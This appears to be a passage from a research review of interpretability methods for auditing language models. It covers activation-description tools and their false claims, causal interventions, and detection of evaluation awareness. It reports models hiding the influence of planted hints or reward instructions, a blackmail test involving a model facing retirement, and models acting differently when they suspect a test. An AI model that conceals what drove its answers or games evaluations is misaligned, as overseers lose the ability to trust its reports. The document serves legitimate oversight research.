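Claims about the text that the target was processing are the easiest to check, because anyone can read that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and this share stayed roughly flat throughout training. Broad claims were correct more often than specific ones. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, the text supported about 64 per cent of claims about its theme, 28 per cent of claims about particular people or things, and 24 per cent of claims about details such as quotations.

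*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found even more false claims in the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. The paper also measured how much a separate AI judge could work out about a text from the description alone.

| Target model | Claims the text contradicts or does not support | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation chosen from ten |
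|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

A mostly false description can still score well in the last two columns, because a rough idea of the text is often enough to choose between a few possible answers. In one text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly mentioned a real name but gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

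When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models, false claims became more common as the FVE rose. An index combining false claims with badly written passages correlated with the FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, so this does not show that better rebuilding causes confabulation. The increase does conflict with the flat rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs, but it is hard to say why because the target models, the judges and the definition of a false claim were all different.

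Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest giving more weight to claims that recur. They ran the NLA at each of the last ten word positions in a text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more often true. However, the ten descriptions are not independent evidence, so their odds can't simply be multiplied together. Neighbouring activations share much of their content, and the same verbalizer describes them all, so a habitual mistake can recur too. Broad claims may also explain part of the pattern, since they are more often true and probably recur more often.

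### Whether the reconstructor can check a claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could separate true claims from false ones. If a claim reflects something in the activation, deleting it should make the reconstruction worse. They deleted claims one at a time and found that removing a true claim increased the error more, on average, than removing a false one. But the differences were noisy, and they concluded that the reconstructor was only a weak checker of single claims.

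Deleting a false claim also hurt the reconstruction more if the claim was related to the text. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor therefore rewards closeness rather than truth. For example, the name of the wrong king from the right dynasty still points to roughly the right activation. They add that if false claims lowered the verbalizer's reward, training should have made them rarer, but it did not.

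Dingeto replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. He tested 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and only about 2 per cent of the replacements made the rebuilt activation noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the method is not very sensitive. In a related control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. The descriptions rebuilt the activation well when paraphrased but badly when their content words were masked, which suggests that the rebuild score depends mostly on the general subject.

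Many of the details may not be in the activation. Dingeto also used probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read a single property from an activation. After correcting for chance, the probes recovered about 6 per cent of specific facts, compared with about 18 per cent for the general subject. Because Claude's notes in the warm start were full of specifics, the verbalizer may have learned to supply details whether or not the activation contains them.

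### Identifying a state without describing it

Even a description with no mistakes about the text could be wrong about what the model is doing. Šekrst and Geld imagine an NLA that describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. Those two words may be all the reconstructor needs to rebuild the right activation. An auditor would care more about the part on softening bad news, but deleting it might leave the rebuilt activation unchanged. If someone replaced that part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new words changed the rebuilt activation. A false account would score as well as a true one if both produced the same activation.

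In practice, most words probably move the rebuilt activation a little, and Šekrst and Geld present their example as a limiting case. Denamganaï measured how much a single false claim matters. Using descriptions of 40 conversations, he tested which of two descriptions led the reconstructor to produce an activation closer to the real one. This test favours the NLA, because a human reader would not have the real activation. The description written for a conversation did better than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it did better than copies of itself with one claim changed only 60 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 7 points, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

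One of these copies differed only in having "copyright" in place of "trademark". Changes of this kind increased the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and using the description of another conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees. The reconstruction was therefore less accurate from a true description in new words than from a false one in nearly the same words.

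The 60 per cent figure may exaggerate the problem. Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true, but Lek and colleagues found that more than nine in ten claims in an NLA's descriptions for the same model lacked support in the text. If the original claim was false, the test compared two false claims and had no right answer. The angles don't depend on this assumption in the same way, because they show how little the rebuilt state changes when one claim changes.

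### Starting from false descriptions

In another experiment in 2026, researchers asked Claude to write notes in which every statement was false, then used them to warm-start an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For a text about Latin American textile art, for example, the notes said the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. A second NLA started from ordinary notes. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored how many claims in each NLA's descriptions were plausible, meaning true of the text.

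| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end of training, the two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although 99.3 per cent of the claims from the NLA with the false start were implausible. Training to rebuild activations barely corrected those claims, and it made the descriptions from the NLA with the ordinary start less accurate. A high FVE is therefore poor evidence that the claims in a description are true.

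The researchers also added the same irrelevant sentence, a demand for the destruction of Carthage, to every note. It disappeared from the descriptions after about an eighth of the joint training. An identical sentence for every activation does not help the reconstructor tell activations apart, and it uses up space in a description of limited length. But a false claim can survive if it varies with the activation, as when texts about dogs regularly produce claims about cats.

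The false start may have succeeded partly because Claude's false notes usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for a good rebuild. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of ordinary notes, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. The experiment also used a small model and relatively few documents, and even its ordinary NLA made far fewer plausible claims than the one for Opus 4.6. Larger models may confabulate less, but the experiment still shows that the FVE alone would not reveal whether they do.

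### What a good rebuild does support

A description from which the right activation can be rebuilt contains some information about that activation, because the verbalizer never has access to the text. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They asked an AI judge a question like "Who lent the book?" and gave it a description of either the right text or the other one. After a few hundred rounds of joint training, the judge assigned the correct answer roughly three to eleven times as much probability with the right description as with the other, up from two to three times after the warm start. The descriptions therefore contain some specific information as well as the general subject, even though most of their claims fail when checked individually.

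Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat a successful rebuild as proof. They recommend reading descriptions for themes and checking any conclusion by other means, as they did for their case studies in the audit of Opus 4.6. They also found that the descriptions mostly agreed with the results of sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many simpler components. But a component usually stands for a broad concept, so this agreement does not confirm a description's specific claims.

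They also point out that the verbalizer is itself a large language model and could infer things that are not in the activation. Nobody can trace a phrase in a description to a part of the activation. A model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into it. The writing in the descriptions gets worse as training continues. Each activation takes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to describe, so covering every position is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

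Their figures on false claims cover only claims about the text. Claims about what a model is planning or why it gave an answer usually can't be checked against anything, so nobody knows how many are false. Šekrst and Geld propose treating the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum for uncheckable ones. This is a sensible precaution, but no experiment has shown that the rate for uncheckable claims is higher.

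### Proposed repairs

Researchers have since proposed several ways to make such descriptions more reliable. Dingeto's method, RECAP, changes the target model instead of the NLA. While the target trains, simple formulas try to read chosen content from its activations, such as which of 64 words appeared in the recent text. Training then minimises

(error in predicting text) + w · (error of the formulas),

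where w sets how much the second term counts. This pushes the target to store the chosen content in a form that is easy to read. In the artificial stories, new NLAs trained on such targets stated the chosen content correctly nearly every time, and the private codes disappeared.

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text. When an NLA's description included the claim that one of the chosen words had appeared, the claim was right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent without RECAP. A separate probe worked better than the NLA, scoring a true claim above a false one 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without RECAP. When Dingeto edited descriptions to contain a lie that raised the reconstruction score as much as possible, the probe still ranked true claims above the lies 95 per cent of the time, while the probe on an ordinary model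 did no better than chance.

With 64 words, RECAP had no clear effect on how well the model predicted text, but with 512 it made predictions noticeably worse. Developers have to choose the content in advance and keep up the extra training, because the benefit fades within a few hundred training steps without it. Dingeto found no benefit for words outside the chosen set, so the method would be little help in finding a goal that nobody had thought to include. He also notes that the method confirms what an activation stores, not what the model uses.

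Lek and colleagues keep the target but change how the reconstructor scores a description. Suppose a description of the dog text in the earlier example says only that the subject is dogs or law courts. This rules out cooking and football, but the two remaining activations, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), point in opposite directions. Any single guess of length 1 has an average squared error of 2, the same as with no description, so the verbalizer gets no credit for ruling out those two subjects.

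Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. If noise has moved the dog activation halfway towards cooking, the description rules out cooking, and the estimate moves back towards dogs. The reconstructor thus learns the range of activations that fit a description, instead of a single best guess. Across three open models, Flow-NLA kept substantial gains in useful information, limited the growth in confabulation and produced fewer badly written passages. But the reward comes from predicting the activation, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still favour unsupported wording.

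*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes AVPO, a method with no reconstructor. One model tries to write out the original text, of up to 64 tokens, from the text's final activation. A separate question-answering model, frozen during training, receives only the rebuilt text and answers one question about the gist and one about a detail. Training favours rebuilt texts that lead to correct answers and contain the right names and numbers. An auditor can read the rebuilt text before anyone asks a question about it, which makes it easier to tell whether a wrong answer came from the rebuilding or the answering.

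With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the best earlier method in the comparison scored 45.4 per cent on gist and 53.1 per cent on detail, while the best AVPO versions scored 62.5 and 62.4 per cent. On medical summaries, AVPO also invented patients' names far less often than methods trained to answer questions directly. However, the main comparison did not include NLAs, and the same model supplied the training rewards and judged the answers, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce the kind of answer that model scores highly. The reward training also made the text more repetitive. In the version that scored 62.5 on gist, more than a third of the outputs consisted largely of repeated phrases, up from under 2 per cent before that training.

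All three methods mainly improve or check what a description says about the text, which an auditor could usually read anyway. To check claims about a state's purpose, Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the relevant clause and rebuilding the activation from the edited description. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, the reconstruction score is no evidence for the clause, and an auditor should mark the clause as unverified. If the activation changes, the auditor can add the difference to the target's activations and see whether the target's behaviour changes as the clause implies.

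## Changing the cause and watching the output

An interpreter can test a claim about what an internal state means by changing the state. If the claim is right, the model's output should change in a way the interpreter can predict. The prediction has to be specific, because almost any large change to an activation will alter the output somehow. If the model starts producing nonsense, the interpreter learns only that the state mattered for something.

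### Swapping Texas for California

Šekrst and Geld's example of a good check is a test of this kind that Lindsey and colleagues (2025) ran on Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A person would first place Dallas in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. A model might go straight from Dallas to Austin if its training text often mentioned them together, and it would still give the right answer.

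The researchers built an attribution graph, which shows how features, the recognisable components of a model's internal state, contribute to one another and to the output. In the graph, a feature for Texas became active before the model produced "Austin". This suggested that the model used Texas as a middle step, but did not prove it. The researchers then suppressed the Texas feature and substituted one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

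If later steps had ignored the Texas feature, the answer would have stayed the same. But the feature might simply push towards the word "Austin", and its California counterpart towards "Sacramento". Asking for the state's largest city would help rule this out.

| What the Texas feature does | Capital, after the swap | Largest city, after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Tells later steps which state to look up | Sacramento | Los Angeles |
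| Nothing that affects the answer | Austin | Houston |
| Pushes towards the name of the capital | Sacramento | probably Sacramento |

The features in the graph came from a substitute model, trained to imitate Haiku 3.5 but built so that researchers could see its components. A substitute can produce the same outputs as the original through different internal steps. Šekrst and Geld point out that the researchers observed the effect of the swap in Haiku 3.5 itself, so a misleading substitute would probably have predicted effects that did not appear. They think this reduces the problem without removing it, because the features still belong to the substitute. Each graph also takes a lot of human work, so researchers can't check every answer this way.

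Interventions do not always give such a clear result. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studies how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some features responded strongly to one name. Switching off one of these features roughly halved the odds in favour of the right name, so it contributed to the answer. But with fifteen such features off at once, the model still chose correctly on 98 per cent of prompts. When an intervention changes nothing, the state may therefore be irrelevant, or the model may have other ways to reach the same answer.

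The features that responded most exclusively to one name tended to have less effect on the output. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features still responded to their names, but switching them off changed the output much less. This is a small study of one old model, but it shows why an interpreter should repeat an intervention in new settings before relying on it.

### Editing a description

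A natural language autoencoder (NLA) makes it quicker to intervene, because someone can edit its description of an activation and rebuild the activation from the new text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a rhyming couplet. The first line is about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and the model normally ends the second with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model started the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit.

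The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt one activation from the original description and one from the edited version, and took the difference Δ between them. They then added this difference to the model's real activation h at the line break:

h → h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

Here α sets the size of the change relative to the length of h. Using the difference instead of the rebuilt activation itself preserves the parts of h that the description left out. Adding a chosen vector to a model's activations is called steering.

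With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the rhyme planning. The plan in Opus 4.6 may have more effect at another layer, or the model may spread it over several words.

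This shows that the edited part of the state affects the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the state is a plan, because the word "mouse" was in the edited description. Steering with that description might make the model more likely to write "mouse" even when it has no rhyme to complete.

Another experiment avoids this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 hidden instructions with a formula that rewarded even numbers, followed by a user's request for a random odd number between 0 and 100. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions did mention the reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions and steered with the difference at a single position, the end of the formula. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and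 more often than when they steered with a random vector. It always answered with a number.

This is a stronger test because the edit did not contain the answer. If steering had only promoted the edited word, the model would have been more likely to write "penalty", but that would not explain why it switched to odd numbers. The switch makes sense if later steps use the information about the reward to choose a number.

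The change may have erased the information about the reward rather than reversed the model's belief about it. The user had asked for an odd number, so erasing that information would also bring back odd answers. The random vector shows that general disruption is not enough to do this, but it would not necessarily erase this particular information. Asking for any number, odd or even, would be a better test. If the model now treats even numbers as penalised, it should choose odd ones, and if it has lost the information, it should give its usual mix.

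Šekrst and Geld also object that the steering vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The experiment then shows that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. The effect is fragile too. Small changes to the prompt alter how often Opus 4.6 gives even numbers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the behaviour in the public version of the model.

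### A belief that nobody can observe

A model may behave well in a safety test only because it recognises the test. Sometimes it writes that it suspects one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether NLAs could detect this evaluation awareness when the model did not mention it.

In one test, developers check whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after it learns that he is about to have it retired and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention suspecting a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

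Nobody can check the description directly against what the model believed at that point. The researchers made three kinds of change that should raise or lower the model's belief that it is in a test, and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed accordingly. For each transcript, they picked 50 random positions in the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each. An AI grader judged whether each description referred to a test. If any of the 50 did, the transcript counted as showing awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent. Another grader looked for awareness that the model had stated in its own text.

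They first compared ordinary use with 16 evaluations, 7 of the model's conduct and 9 of its abilities. Measured awareness was above 5 per cent on 10 of the 16, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated any awareness. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4 per cent) of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, and both were about designing evaluations. It also flagged few transcripts from outside users, including in a set of harmful requests and attempts to get round the model's safeguards.

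The researchers treated 4 per cent as a rough estimate of the method's background noise, but with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 14 per cent. An evaluation that scores just above 5 per cent may therefore not differ from ordinary coding. The rule for counting a transcript is also sensitive to rare mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and its mistakes were independent, about 5 per cent of transcripts would count as aware by accident. Scores well above 5 per cent are more convincing.

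The researchers then steered the model. They took its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested, subtracted its activations on a matched prompt without that statement, and added or subtracted the resulting difference at every layer. Adding the difference raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, including two tests of knowledge on which the model never stated that it suspected a test. In earlier data from nine evaluations of conduct, the model showed almost no measured or stated awareness on six, even without steering. On the other three, both fell steadily as the researchers subtracted more.

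This result may partly reflect how the researchers made the vector. They added material about testing to the activations, then used the NLA to describe those activations. More mentions of testing show that the NLA can detect such material, but the model may not have produced any of it on its own. The fall after subtraction is more informative, because the researchers were removing something the descriptions had picked up before they intervened.

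Finally, they had Claude rewrite the user prompts from eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

The measure also missed awareness that the model had put into words, with stated awareness higher than measured awareness on the blackmail test. The measure samples only fifty positions in a response thousands of words long, so most of them fall outside the passage about the test. But the NLA's descriptions did not mention a test even right next to such passages, and the researchers do not know why. They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A score of 20 per cent does not mean that the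 model believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time.

### Suspicion or an artificial-looking prompt

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model differs between tests and ordinary use, but object that none of the three manipulations shows that this state is a belief about being tested. Tests often look artificial, with invented names, tidy problems and standard formats. A state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would also be more active on tests, respond to the same steering and weaken when someone made the prompts more realistic.

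Some of the descriptions that counted as aware fit this alternative. One described the text as "consistent with swebench task format", SWE-bench being a well-known set of programming problems. A model can represent this format without representing that it is in a test, and the NLA's verbalizer could have made the connection on its own. The harmful requests from outside users are some evidence against the objection, because measured awareness on them was low even though attempts to get round a model's safeguards can be as contrived as any test. But they may be contrived in different ways from tests.

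To separate the two readings, researchers would need prompts whose appearance and purpose do not match. Real students paste exam questions into chatbots, so some ordinary requests look like a benchmark. Researchers would also need the opposite, a natural-looking prompt that the model has reason to think is a test. They can't just tell the model it is a test, because the NLA might repeat the word "test" from the prompt. They could instead train one copy of the model on documents which mention that test conversations always refer to a certain fictional town, and leave a second copy untrained on them. A message that names the town would look equally natural to both copies.

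| Prompt | Measured awareness if the state is a belief about being tested | Measured awareness if the state tracks artificial appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Exam question from a student, with clear signs that it is real homework | low | high |
| Natural message naming the town, sent to the informed copy | high | low |
| The same message, sent to the uninformed copy | low | low |

Even if the results matched the pattern predicted for belief, some doubt would remain, because the town's name might bring up the idea of testing in general without any belief about this conversation. Researchers could then look at behaviour. If the informed copy acts more cautiously whenever the town appears, and steering the state in the opposite direction removes that caution, the state would be much harder to dismiss as a reaction to words or style.

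### Different explanations that pass the same test

Several explanations may fit the results of even a well-designed intervention. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Simple logical steps can compute XOR in many ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "1 and 0" and for "0 and 1", and give 1 if either is present. The network gives the same answers whichever method it uses.

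The researchers first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 that did so perfectly. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network that behaved like its steps. They used interchange interventions, in which a researcher runs a network on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The Texas swap works similarly. The researchers considered only two candidate algorithms, yet 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the network passed every test. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so the tests could not show which one the network used.

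Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the typical number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce it further. All these networks are tiny compared with a language model. The researchers could not search all of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 working circuits in its final layers alone.

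Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that the problem gets worse when researchers can choose any translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's steps. They proved that, under some assumptions, every algorithm then fits every network that performs the task. One assumption is that different inputs put the network into different states. A complicated enough translation can then identify the input from the state and calculate the algorithm's value at that step. Another assumption is that, in each layer, some state leads to each output, so the translation can pick a state that produces whatever output the algorithm requires.

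They tested this on language models with a task like Munigety's, completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. Even in untrained models, whose numbers were still random, they found translations that passed 100 per cent of the interchange tests. Such models cannot do the task, so the translation must have supplied the algorithm. The researchers measured these scores on prompts they had not used to fit the translation, so testing on new prompts of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. Simple linear translations, such as rotations, came close to a perfect score only in a fully trained model.

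A researcher with enough freedom can make almost any explanation fit, just as Quine's translator can always adjust one part of a manual to save another. The same concern applies to the reconstructor in an NLA, which is a large and flexible translator. But Sutter and colleagues trained their translations to pass interchange tests, while the NLA's two models were trained only to rebuild activations. Nobody adjusted them to make the edit from "reward" to "penalty" produce odd numbers, so that result is harder to attribute to the translator.

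### Whether the rivals matter

Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Any explanation that lets someone predict or control a network may be good enough if that is all they want to do. This came up in a dispute over a method for finding the part of a network's state that corresponds to a step in an algorithm. Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions based on the method can activate pathways the network does not normally use, and so mislead researchers about how it works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still allow people to predict and manipulate the network. That is a good answer for someone who wants to control a model, but it helps less if an auditor needs to know why a model behaved well in a test, because two explanations may both fit the test results but imply different behavior after release.

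In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply directly to Sutter and colleagues. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network may implement every algorithm that some translation fits, but they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new situations. In one example, a child sees two pairs of pictures and has to decide whether both pairs match or both differ. Someone might explain the child's success by saying that the child judges each pair and then compares the judgements. If this describes a general ability and doesn't just fit the original pictures, a child who has only done the task with shapes and faces, but can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, should also succeed when one pair consists of arrows.

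Geiger and colleagues think contrived translations will usually fail this kind of test, because they have little to do with how the system handles a new input. They cite Huang and colleagues, who found that explanations obtained with linear translations helped predict how models would perform on altered versions of a task. Geiger and colleagues seem right about what to test, but the new cases have to differ in kind from the old ones, since Sutter's translations did well on new prompts of the same kind. More than one explanation could still pass the test.

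Explanations that look different may describe the same process. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the groups achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

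To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. The method found different circuits for the two rules, and these did different things. It could still have missed very small differences in the copying task, or differences within a single component. The measured accuracy of some circuits also depended on how strict the test was. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit. This made some circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than when the researchers kept only the connections they had selected.

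These results suggest that there are fewer real alternatives than circuits. They do not address the different algorithms that Méloux and colleagues found for XOR, because those are incompatible accounts of the network's intermediate computations.

Researchers can also make narrower claims that do not depend on finding the one true explanation. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out which claims about a network's internal workings a limited number of experiments can establish. They define a distance D* as the average evidence that one trial gives against the closest mechanism for which the claim would be false. If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim reliably. Otherwise, an experimenter who accepts a probability α of wrongly asserting it needs on average at least

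log(1/α) / D*

trials. With α at 5 per cent, the logarithm is about 3, so a trial that gives 0.1 units of evidence would have to be repeated at least 30 times.

Two small networks in the paper give the same outputs for the same inputs, although one contains feedback loops and the other is a simple chain. Experiments that only set the input and read the output at the usual delay cannot distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit would distinguish the networks with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

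He and colleagues then tested claims about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion adjustable numbers. Before running the interventions, they recorded each claim and how many trials they expected it to need. They established 220 of the 223 claims, and for 89 per cent the number of trials fell within the predicted range. A typical claim was that some group of at most two attention heads, which are units that move information between words, is enough to carry the answer to a question. Such a claim can be true even if several different pairs would work, and it does not establish what the heads represent.

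## Experiments in which the right interpretation is known in advance

Researchers can sometimes check an interpretation of a model directly by arranging in advance what the correct one is. They put a fact, a cause or a goal into the model, let interpreters work without telling them what to look for, and score their reports against what was planted. They do this because they cannot look up why a model gave an answer or what its internal state means.

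| What experimenters plant | Example | How they know it is there |
|---|---|---|
| A cause | A hint in an exam question that the answer is B | The model's answer changes when they delete the hint |
| A fact | A secret word that the model gives clues to but will not say | They trained the model to keep the secret |
| A goal | Pleasing the program that scores the model's answers | They trained the model to behave that way |

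A planted cause, such as a hint, is the easiest to confirm, because experimenters can delete it in each case and measure the effect. A planted goal is harder, because they know what they trained the model to do but not exactly what it learned. If they reward a model for adding chocolate to recipes because scoring programs supposedly favour it, the model may learn to aim for high scores in general or just to add chocolate.

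Experimenters also need models with nothing planted in them, because an interpreter who reports a hidden goal every time will never miss one. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read 50 answers at a time from a model and either described its hidden quirk or concluded that it had none. For a Llama model with no planted quirk, the auditor was right only 8 per cent of the time when the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, and about half the time with two other prompts.

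Suppose 10 out of 100 models have a hidden goal, and an auditor catches all 10 but also accuses half of the others. Then 45 of its 55 accusations would be wrong. Under the strictest prompt, the auditor typically made up a goal of maximising user engagement. That goal is vague enough to fit most models, so a careful reader might discount it.

### Hints in exam questions

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought are faithful by planting causes for their answers. They asked a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint pointing to one of the options. The hint might be a user's opinion, an answer left in the question's metadata, or a visual pattern. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Young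 (2026) summarises these results in *Lie to Me* and extends the test to other models.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation may still be incomplete.

The hint may not have caused every switch. Models sometimes change their answers after trivial changes to a prompt, and with four options, some of the new answers will match the hint by chance. Suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option, 20 of them by chance. If the model mentions the hint in half of the other 80 cases and in none of the 20, its measured rate is 40 per cent although its true rate is 50. Asking each question several times would remove many of the chance switches.

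Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint as Chen and colleagues. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), so the low figures from 2025 do not hold for all reasoning models. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

The rates also depend on which classifier judges the text. Young reports that three classifiers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. For hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with users, some classifiers agreed with each other barely more often than by chance.

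Which text the judge reads also matters, because many models write a long chain of thought and then a short answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. Both texts mentioned the hint in 32.4 per cent of cases, only the chain of thought did in 55.4 per cent, and neither did in 11.8 per cent. A user who saw only the answer would therefore learn of the hint in about a third of cases. But the study searched for keywords, so a chain of thought that mentioned the hint and then claimed to ignore it could count as an acknowledgement.

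How often a model acknowledges one kind of hint may be a poor guide to how often it acknowledges another. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, while solving logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent.

A chain of thought that does not mention a hint is weak evidence that the hint had no effect. Baker and colleagues argue that an incomplete chain of thought can still help someone monitor a model for bad behaviour, because it may reveal the behaviour often enough. However, some kinds of training can make written reasoning less reliable, so a rate measured before further training may not hold afterwards.

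### Training a model to explain itself

Researchers can also use known causes to teach models to give better explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues kept a target model fixed and trained a copy of it to answer three kinds of question about the target.

The first question is what kind of text activates a feature of the target's internal state. For example, a feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might stand for city names. The second is what happens when researchers replace part of the target's state with the state from another sentence. If the target is completing "Paris is the capital of" and they insert its state for "Rome", it may say "Italy" instead of "France". The third is whether the target would answer an exam question differently without a hint, and what its new answer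 would be.

For the second and third questions, the researchers found the right answers by making the change and recording the output. An explanation counted as an exact match only if it correctly predicted both whether the output would change and what it would be. The table gives the scores for explanations of Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model.

| Model giving the explanation | Exact matches, replaced states | Exact matches, removed hints |
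|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after training | 64% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 5% | 9% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change the answer in only 8.6 per cent of the hint cases, although it did so in roughly half of them. The untrained model therefore usually failed to report a hint's influence, much as Claude and DeepSeek-R1 often left hints out of their reasoning.

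The descriptions of features were harder to score. In one test, a language model compared each new description with an existing label for the feature. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 when describing its own features, while copying the label of the most similar known feature scored 59. But the existing labels also came from an automatic method and may be wrong.

In another test, a second model used each description to predict where the feature would be active, and the researchers compared its predictions with the real activity. The correlation was about 0.45 for the new descriptions and 0.43 for the existing labels used in training. The new descriptions were about as good as the labels, but neither predicted the features' activity very precisely.

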